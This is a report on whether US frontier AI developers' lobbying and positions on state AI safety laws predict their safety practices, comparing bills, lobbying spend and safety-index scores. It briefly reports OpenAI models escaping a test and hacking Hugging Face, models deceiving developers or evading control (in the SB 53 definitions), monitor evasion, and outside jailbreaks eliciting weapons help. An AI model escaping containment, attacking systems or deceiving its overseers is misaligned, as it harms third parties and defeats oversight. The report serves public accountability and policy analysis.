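# Do AI companies' public policy positions predict their safety practices?

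## The question and the laws it turns on

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opposed a California bill on the safety of advanced AI in 2025. The bill became law, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to make it stricter, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). What could an outsider have learned from either position about how carefully OpenAI tests and secures its own models?

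The question applies to every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A company's policy position is what it says or does for or against a particular law, including letters to governors, registered lobbying, the work of trade associations it belongs to, campaign money and executives' public remarks. Its safety practice is what it does about risk, which covers how it tests models, what it discloses, how it secures its systems and whether it follows its own rules. Outsiders may infer a company's practice from its position because positions are fairly easy to find, while much of the practice happens inside the company.

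### What "predict" can mean

The claim that positions predict practice could mean any of three things. The first is that, at a given time, companies that back safety laws generally have better safety practices than companies that oppose them. Testing this takes only two rankings of the same companies at the same date, one by policy position and one by safety practices.

Another claim is that a company's policy position this year predicts its conduct next year, such as whether it will keep a promise to test a model before releasing it. This claim can be false even if positions match practices at a given time, because a company may endorse a law while its practices are good and loosen them later.

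The most demanding claim is that a company's policy position adds to what an outsider already knows about its safety practices. Suppose a customer has read a company's test reports and followed its security record. If learning of an endorsement would not change the customer's estimate of the company, the endorsement adds no information, even if endorsements and good practice are correlated across the industry. Formally, the claim is that P(S | E, R) > P(S | R), where S is sound practice, E is the endorsement and R is the rest of the public record.

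Four explanations compete for whatever pattern turns up:

- Positions reveal real concern: the people who run the company worry about the risks, and both its lobbying and its engineering follow from that.
- Positions are empty, since a letter of support costs little and binds the company to nothing.
- Positions follow commercial interest, and a company backs the law that helps it or hurts its rivals.
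- Positions follow from practice already in place, because a company that already does what a bill requires gives up little by supporting it.

More than one of these can be true of the same company, and they support different kinds of prediction. If companies endorse what they already do, their endorsements will match their practice at the time but give little reason to expect good conduct once the practice becomes expensive.

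### Safety frameworks and system cards

Current state laws rely largely on two kinds of document that companies were publishing before any law required them. One is the safety framework, a company's published rules for which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Typically, the company names a capability, such as giving expert help to someone building a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the company adds the protections the framework prescribes or withholds the model until they are in place.

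A system card, or model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. An outsider can compare the card with the company's framework to see whether any promised tests are missing. But the company writes both documents, so the comparison is limited to what it chooses to disclose.

In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This finding gives some support to the last of the four explanations, because a developer that already had a framework and regularly published system cards was largely being asked to continue its existing practices.

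### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's earlier attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have required much more than publication. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Developers of the largest models, and the firms supplying their computing power, would have had to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In August 2024, after advice from industry, Wiener amended the bill to drop a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. Bustamante's account of the bill's passage, written for a European legal newsletter, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

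Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and scale without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A company's opposition to SB 1047 therefore does not show whether it wanted regulation and shared the governor's objections, or used those objections to avoid regulation altogether.

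SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took a lighter approach. It built on an expert report Newsom had requested (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes the principle as one where companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to check their claims.

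The law covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates matters for a company such as xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model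 will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Under SB 53, each company picks its own thresholds, and its framework must describe how it defines them and what it does when a model reaches them. The law itself sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to publish or report, or making materially false statements about its compliance. Only the attorney general can bring a case. Slightly perversely, a company that writes precise, strict rules gives the state more to enforce than one that writes vague rules.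 The maximum fine per violation is also small, at about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold and far less for larger companies.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other two triggers are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk.

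In 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that the hack fell outside that law, SB 53. California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

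The public will not see the incident reports that companies file, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. It also exempts the summaries that large developers send the state about risks from models they use internally. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly account of incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers can't use it to compare companies such as Meta and Anthropic. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, which may bring out more about individual companies than the yearly account does.

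### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's SB 53, but amendments brought the two into line. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, complaining in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes this history. A company's position on the Act needs a date because a statement from 2025 may refer to the text before it was amended. The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules.

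Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 2026 | July 2026 |
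| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

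The Act's main new requirement is an annual independent audit. Each large developer will have to hire an auditor to judge whether it has substantially complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. From 2028, outsiders should therefore have a regular independent account of whether a company's conduct matches its written rules. California also moved towards outside checking in its 2026 session with two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised framework for AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and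 Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The three state laws apply to any major developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company has its offices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the laws are effectively a national framework.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies that offer general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

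Signatories to the safety chapter agree to write a framework, evaluate their models against it, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A company that declines to sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose them on these companies.

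Outsiders can tell where a company stands on the Code more easily than on the American bills, because each signature has a date and a company's name on it, and a company can sign one chapter without signing the others.

### The push for federal preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, and it threatens all three state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws. None of these actions is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's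 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and Congress had not passed a preemption statute by the end of November 2026.

The White House did obtain a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, along with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a document promising internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Because all five developers signed, signing doesn't distinguish them from one another.

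Congress is debating how much state AI law to override. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The leading bill since then, the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. A company that tells Congress it favours a national standard could mean either version, and if it means the FRONTIER Act's, it is asking Congress to end the audits that Illinois has just enacted.

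## How to establish a company's position

The best evidence of a company's position is a document the company itself filed that states whether it supports or opposes a specific version of a bill. Most of the public record is weaker evidence. A company may report that it lobbied on a subject without reporting which side it took, leave the argument to a trade association, or stay silent while its chief executive posts an opinion. The records below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest evidence.

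### Positions registered with a legislature

Companies that write to a California legislative committee about a bill can register support, opposition or a position in between. On SB 1047, Anthropic registered "support if amended", Google "oppose unless amended" and Meta "concerns".

The in-between labels are hard to compare. A company that registers "support if amended" and one that registers "oppose unless amended" may want the same changes and differ only in what they will do if they don't get them. An outsider would have to compare the amendments requested in Anthropic's and Google's letters to find out how far apart the two companies were. A company that registers "concerns" commits to even less. Meta registered only concerns about SB 1047 but lobbied against it as overly broad, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies from the Future of Life Institute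 (FLI). FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

Before a hearing, committee staff write a bill analysis, which summarises the bill, quotes letters from both sides and lists everyone who has registered a position. The last analysis of SB 53 is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September 2025. It lists Anthropic as a supporter. The other four companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, had registered no position. It also lists several associations that represent technology companies, including the Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, which both registered as "oppose unless amended".

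A company's absence from the lists is weak evidence that it is neutral, because it may be lobbying through an association or writing to the governor instead. The lists can also be out of date. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the latest amendments had come out only the week before.

Those amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic announced its endorsement on 8 September, three days after the final amendments, so it endorsed the version without audits. That doesn't show whether Anthropic would have backed the earlier text, though in 2026 it did endorse Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits.

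The letters quoted in a bill analysis often contain more information than its lists of supporters and opponents. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", which fits the explanation that companies endorse what they already do. It also argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce jointly objected that the bill ignored small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Meeting the first objection would have widened the law, while meeting the other two would have softened it. Their listed position, "oppose unless amended", doesn't show this difference.

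### Letters to governors

A company's letter to a governor about a bill is strong evidence of its position. The company signs the letter and gives reasons, and it goes to the one person who can veto the bill, usually when the text is nearly settled. But a letter has no standard field for marking support or opposition, so readers have to work out which side the company is on.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom urging California to "harmonize" its rules with federal and global ones instead of adding its own. It argued that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". The letter is absent from the Assembly analysis because OpenAI never registered a position there, so anyone relying on the registered lists would have missed an important statement of its views on California's plans.

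### Comments to federal agencies

Federal agencies invite written comments on proposed rules and broader plans. A company writes at length and in its own name, and the agency normally publishes the comment. But the company can choose what to discuss, so it may fill its comment with requests about power lines and chip policy without mentioning a safety bill it is fighting elsewhere.

The largest recent set of public comments concerns the AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy. The White House took comments from 6 February to 15 March 2025, while it was preparing the plan, and published 10,068 of them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed the whole set in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. They read 45 submissions closely, including those of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They also used a language model to sort every comment by type of organisation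 and give it up to two labels from a list of six "worldviews". For instance, an "accelerationist" stresses speed and deregulation, while a "safety advocate" prioritises preventing catastrophic and long-term risks.

The researchers compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their classifications matched for about 99 percent of organisation types and about 85 percent of worldviews. The researchers then used Gemini, which was cheaper, discarded 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, and corrected some errors by hand. That left 9,583 comments, of which only 16 came from large technology companies.

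Carvão and colleagues found that industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation and, with the notable exception of Anthropic, largely did not advocate for safety. Anthropic proposed that if evidence showed critical national security risks from AI systems, developers like itself should have to test for them. The researchers classified OpenAI and Meta as accelerationists, and both companies asked for federal preemption of state laws. They put Google among the "responsible AI advocates" because it supported model cards and rules that vary with risk, but elsewhere grouped it with the accelerationists because it also wanted preemption. They did not study xAI.

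Reading the submissions closely is much more useful for judging these companies than the automated sorting. Two models can agree on a label and both be wrong, and the researchers had to write special rules to keep some of the categories apart. Google, for example, asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that would affect frontier AI models", which is clear without a label.

Most companies are less direct about their positions. In a short talk (*The White House AI Action Plan*), FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, gave his personal view that companies that complain of a "fragmented" regulatory environment mean that they want to stop states from acting. He is right about Google, which made this complaint and asked for preemption in the same sentence. But Anthropic also complained of a "patchwork of state regulations", in the same letter in which it asked California to pass SB 53.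 An outsider therefore can't establish a company's position from the complaint alone, and needs to check whether the company goes on to support a state bill or asks Congress to override it.

A company's public comments are better evidence of what it wants than of whether its reasons are sound. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests related to AI, and used a language model to extract the evidence each one cited. Among comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

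### Federal lobbying reports

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies report each quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which bodies they contacted. They don't have to report which side they took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, in the second quarter of 2026. A company trying to weaken safety standards could have reported the same subject in the same words.

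Lobbying spending has grown quickly. In the first quarter, Meta spent $7.1 million, Google $2.9 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*). Anthropic had spent $360,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, Semafor). Its total for the first nine months of the year was about $19 million.

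The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The difference may arise because some counts add the separate reports of outside lobbying firms. It is safer to take a trend from a single source than to combine figures from two.

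A company's lobbying spending doesn't show how strongly it opposes regulation, because lobbying reports don't record which side the company took. Anthropic, which has supported more safety bills than the others, outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters. The reports therefore can't establish the claim that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO itself noted that some companies favour more oversight.

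The totals also cover everything a company lobbies on. Meta's $5.9 million includes lobbying on issues other than AI, and any sum SpaceX reports includes its rocket and satellite business as well as xAI. Federal reports omit state lobbying, and of the policies that matter most here, only preemption is federal. The reports therefore don't cover what the companies told legislators in California, New York or Illinois.

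### Trade associations

A trade association lobbies for its members, who fund it and have some say over its policy. A company can therefore oppose a bill without doing so in its own name. CCIA's members include Google and Meta, and TechNet represents Google. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance.

An association's position is evidence of what its members think, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is. Members disagree, and the association may follow the most vocal members or settle on a position that none of them objects to. A member that dislikes the result can say so in public or resign. If it does neither, an outsider can reasonably conclude that it finds the position tolerable. The public record rarely supports the stronger conclusion that the company asked for the position.

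### Campaign money

Large political donations in the United States often go to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they stay independent of candidates. Others go to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

The best-known AI super PAC is Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. It aims to fight "burdensome regulation", which it says includes safety testing before release and liability requirements. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million, through two subsidiaries, on candidates of both parties who support a national framework for AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which favours guardrails on AI and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates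 from both parties. These details come from the Future of Life Institute.

Meta has its own political committees. In August and September 2025 it announced Meta California, for state politics, and the American Technology Excellence Project, reportedly with tens of millions of dollars for each. Meta supplied that money and Anthropic supplied its $20 million, so each contribution was clearly the company's own act. Neither contribution shows a position on a particular bill, though, because candidates vote on many issues and a committee may choose them for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

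Brockman's case is less clear. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, has said that OpenAI does not directly fund any super PACs. But Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies and individuals that had together given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups by September 2026. Both statements could be true, because the $180 million includes money given to dark money groups, and Lehane was speaking some months earlier and only about direct funding of super PACs. Quartz (2026) gives a higher figure of at least $265 million by July, but it counts what the industry had committed to super PACs, which may include money not yet given.

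An executive's political donation is legally personal, and the executive may hold views that the board does not share. But Brockman, who gave part of Leading the Future's $125 million, helps to run OpenAI, and the group's demand for a national framework resembles what OpenAI itself has asked for. The reasonable course is to record the donation as Brockman's and treat it as evidence about OpenAI's leadership, but not as OpenAI's position on any bill. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in 2026, so a single code for "OpenAI and its executives" would have to be both for and against regulation.

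### Executives' remarks

Interviews and social media posts rank last as evidence because they take little effort, the company can disown them, and they often concern hypothetical policies rather than bills. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of these statements depended on rival companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on undefined terms. An outsider can't infer a company's position on SB 53 from such statements.

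Remarks by a company's staff are more useful when they address a named bill and there is no better evidence of the company's position. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised the RAISE Act in 2025. His criticism is evidence that Anthropic does not welcome every safety bill, but it does not establish that the company opposed the Act.

### The five companies compared

The table shows each company's position on the four state bills and on preemption. The evidence comes mainly from pages 107 and 108 of the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. The institute registered its own support for SB 53, so it isn't neutral, but it links its entries to letters, news reports and association filings that readers can check.

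"Supports" and "opposes" mean the company took the position itself. "Association opposes" means the evidence is a position taken by a trade group the company belongs to. "None found" may mean the company was silent or that nobody recorded what it said. An asterisk marks a code that a careful reader could dispute. In the last column, support for preemption usually counts against state safety laws.

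| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leans towards support*, per FLI | Supports, per Assembly committee | None found, per FLI | Supports, per FLI | Opposes, per FLI |
| OpenAI | Opposes, per FLI | Opposes*, per letter quoted by FLI | None found, per FLI | Supports, per FLI | Supports, per FLI |
| Google | Opposes, per FLI | Association opposes, per FLI | Association opposes, per FLI | Association opposes*, per FLI | Supports, per Carvão and colleagues |
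| Meta | Opposes, per FLI | Association opposes*, per Assembly committee | Association opposes, per FLI | Association opposes*, per FLI | Supports, per FLI |
| xAI | Chief executive supports*, per FLI | None found, per FLI | None found, per FLI | None found, per FLI | None found, per FLI |

Only 12 of the table's 25 cells are based on the company's own statements or filings. Six are based on a trade association's position and one on a post by Elon Musk. The other six are empty, and four of those are xAI's. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in their own names in 2024, but their entries for the three later state bills are based only on their trade associations' positions.

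The codes also apply only to the dates at the top. OpenAI has since asked California to make SB 53 stricter, so its entry in a table for late 2026 would be different.

### The disputed cells

The Future of Life Institute codes OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, while others who follow the companies' lobbying count it as an opponent. They differ on how to treat OpenAI's letter to Newsom. The institute quotes the letter but files it under preemption, because the passages it quotes are about state requirements in general. The letter can also be read as opposition to SB 53, because that was the main frontier safety bill before California's legislature that year and OpenAI was asking the governor not to add requirements of that kind. The table counts it as opposition. A stricter coder, who accepts only positions on a named bill, would leave the cell empty, and could point out that OpenAI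 could have registered its opposition but didn't.

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 also depends on how one reads its letter to Newsom. After Wiener's amendments of August 2024, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this and some provisions still worried it. The Future of Life Institute treats the letter as cautious support and notes that Anthropic helped to shape the final text. Others call it neutral, because someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing might sensibly prefer to wait for a better one. The following year, Anthropic wrote "we encourage the California Legislature to pass SB 53". It could have been that direct in 2024 and chose not to be. "Supports" would therefore be too strong, but "neutral" is a little too weak, because Anthropic told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than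 harm.

xAI took no position on SB 1047. The only evidence of its view is a post on X in which Musk, its chief executive, backed the bill. Musk has far more control over xAI than most executives have over their companies, so there is some case for treating the post as xAI's own view. But anyone who does so should apply the same rule to OpenAI, where Brockman co-founded a super PAC and his political money has supported the opposing side. Counting Musk's post but not the super PAC would favor xAI for no good reason.

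The Future of Life Institute's only evidence that Google and Meta opposed SB 315 is the opposition of CCIA, an association they fund. It cites no statement by either company in its own name. A coder could enter "opposes" for both, if companies are held responsible for the positions of groups they fund, or "none found", because neither company took a side itself. A separate code, "association opposes", would record CCIA's position and let readers decide how much weight to give it.

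Meta's entry for SB 53 shows why that rule has to apply across the whole table. The institute counts TechNet's opposition against Google but codes Meta as having no public stance, even though CCIA, the association it uses as evidence against Meta on SB 315, also registered "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. This report's table therefore treats the two companies alike. Meta did call SB 53 a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it, when the statement could no longer affect the vote. The statement may have made it slightly easier for Newsom to sign the bill.

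### Signing the EU Code

The table omits the European Union's Code of Practice because signing it is both a policy position and a promise about safety practice. The Code is voluntary, so a company that signs publicly accepts the EU's approach, and the safety chapter commits signatories to testing and reporting. Counting a signature as both a policy position and a sign of good practice would make the two match by using the same fact twice. The Future of Life Institute's index already includes the Code among its indicators of how openly companies share information.

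Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

The signatures are an imperfect guide to what companies wanted. OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the AI Act, and Google DeepMind opposed classing general-purpose models as high-risk, yet both later signed the Code. By then the Act bound them whether or not they signed, so signing may have been easier than refusing, even for companies that had argued against the rules. Meta had also lobbied against strict obligations, and it did not sign. Signatures on the safety chapter therefore distinguish Meta from the other four companies, but an outsider can't use them to distinguish Anthropic from xAI.

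## How to measure a company's safety practice

Several organisations publish scorecards that grade AI companies' safety practices against a common list of indicators. Outsiders can use these grades to rank companies by practice and compare that ranking with one based on policy positions. But most scorecards combine the rules a company has written, the tests it has carried out, the information it discloses, and outcomes such as harmful incidents. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, and outsiders can observe some of them much better than others.

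### Rules, tests, disclosure and outcomes

Written rules are the easiest part of a company's safety practice to observe, because companies publish them with dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anyone can compare two versions to see whether a promise has become weaker, but the document can't show whether staff follow it.

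Outsiders learn about a company's tests mainly from its own system cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies often gave too little detail about their evaluations for anyone else to repeat them. Some companies also let outside experts test a model before release, which provides a second account. But the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and that other companies say little about whether testers may publish freely.

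Tests of models that a company uses internally are even harder to observe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about these models. The paper suggests asking how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has checked if the models can fool its monitors. In one outside check, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

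Disclosure is itself partly a safety practice, because customers and governments need warning of risks. It also determines how much outsiders can learn about a company's other safety practices. A company that publishes little may be careless, or it may be careful but secretive, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling the two apart.

Outcomes include incidents, lawsuits and the behaviour of released models. Outsiders can test released models without relying on what developers publish. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It succeeded with xAI's and Google's models for under $300 each, but failed with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes another outside test, which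 measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A third project tracks how models behave as autonomous agents and has found large differences between them (Whitehead, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 2026). All three assess models and provide little evidence about the rest of a company's conduct, such as how well it protects the servers that store its models.

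### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers more of these four things than any other scorecard discussed here, and it includes all five main American developers.

The institute chose 37 indicators in six domains, keeping 35 from the previous edition and adding two, on major safety incidents and military use. It then selected nine companies based on a public leaderboard of model performance from April 2026, evidence of continued investment in frontier models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company.

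Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and benchmark results. On 20 April they also sent the companies a survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protections and the terms on which outsiders test models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, which was a first for the company since the index began.

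Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade by domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute described what each letter should mean but set no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive while another largely ignored it.

Finally, the institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

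| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's grade is a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text, so the numerical scores are safer to use. Large gaps between scores are more informative than small ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of Meta, which is well ahead of xAI. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is really ahead of Google DeepMind, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. If the reviewers disagreed widely, the 0.27 difference between the two companies' scores might mean very little.

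Changes in scores between editions also need careful interpretation. xAI's score fell by 0.52, far more than any other American company's. Some of this may reflect xAI's missing survey response, which left reviewers with less evidence about it than about its American competitors. The two new indicators probably explain little of the fall, since both are in the Current Harms domain, where xAI already had an F in the previous edition.

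The next table gives the five American companies' domain grades. The second column shows which of the four things each domain mainly measures.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Mainly measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | Tests | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current Harms (9) | Outcomes | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | Rules | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
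| Existential Safety (4) | Plans and research | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability (4) | Rules and track record | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
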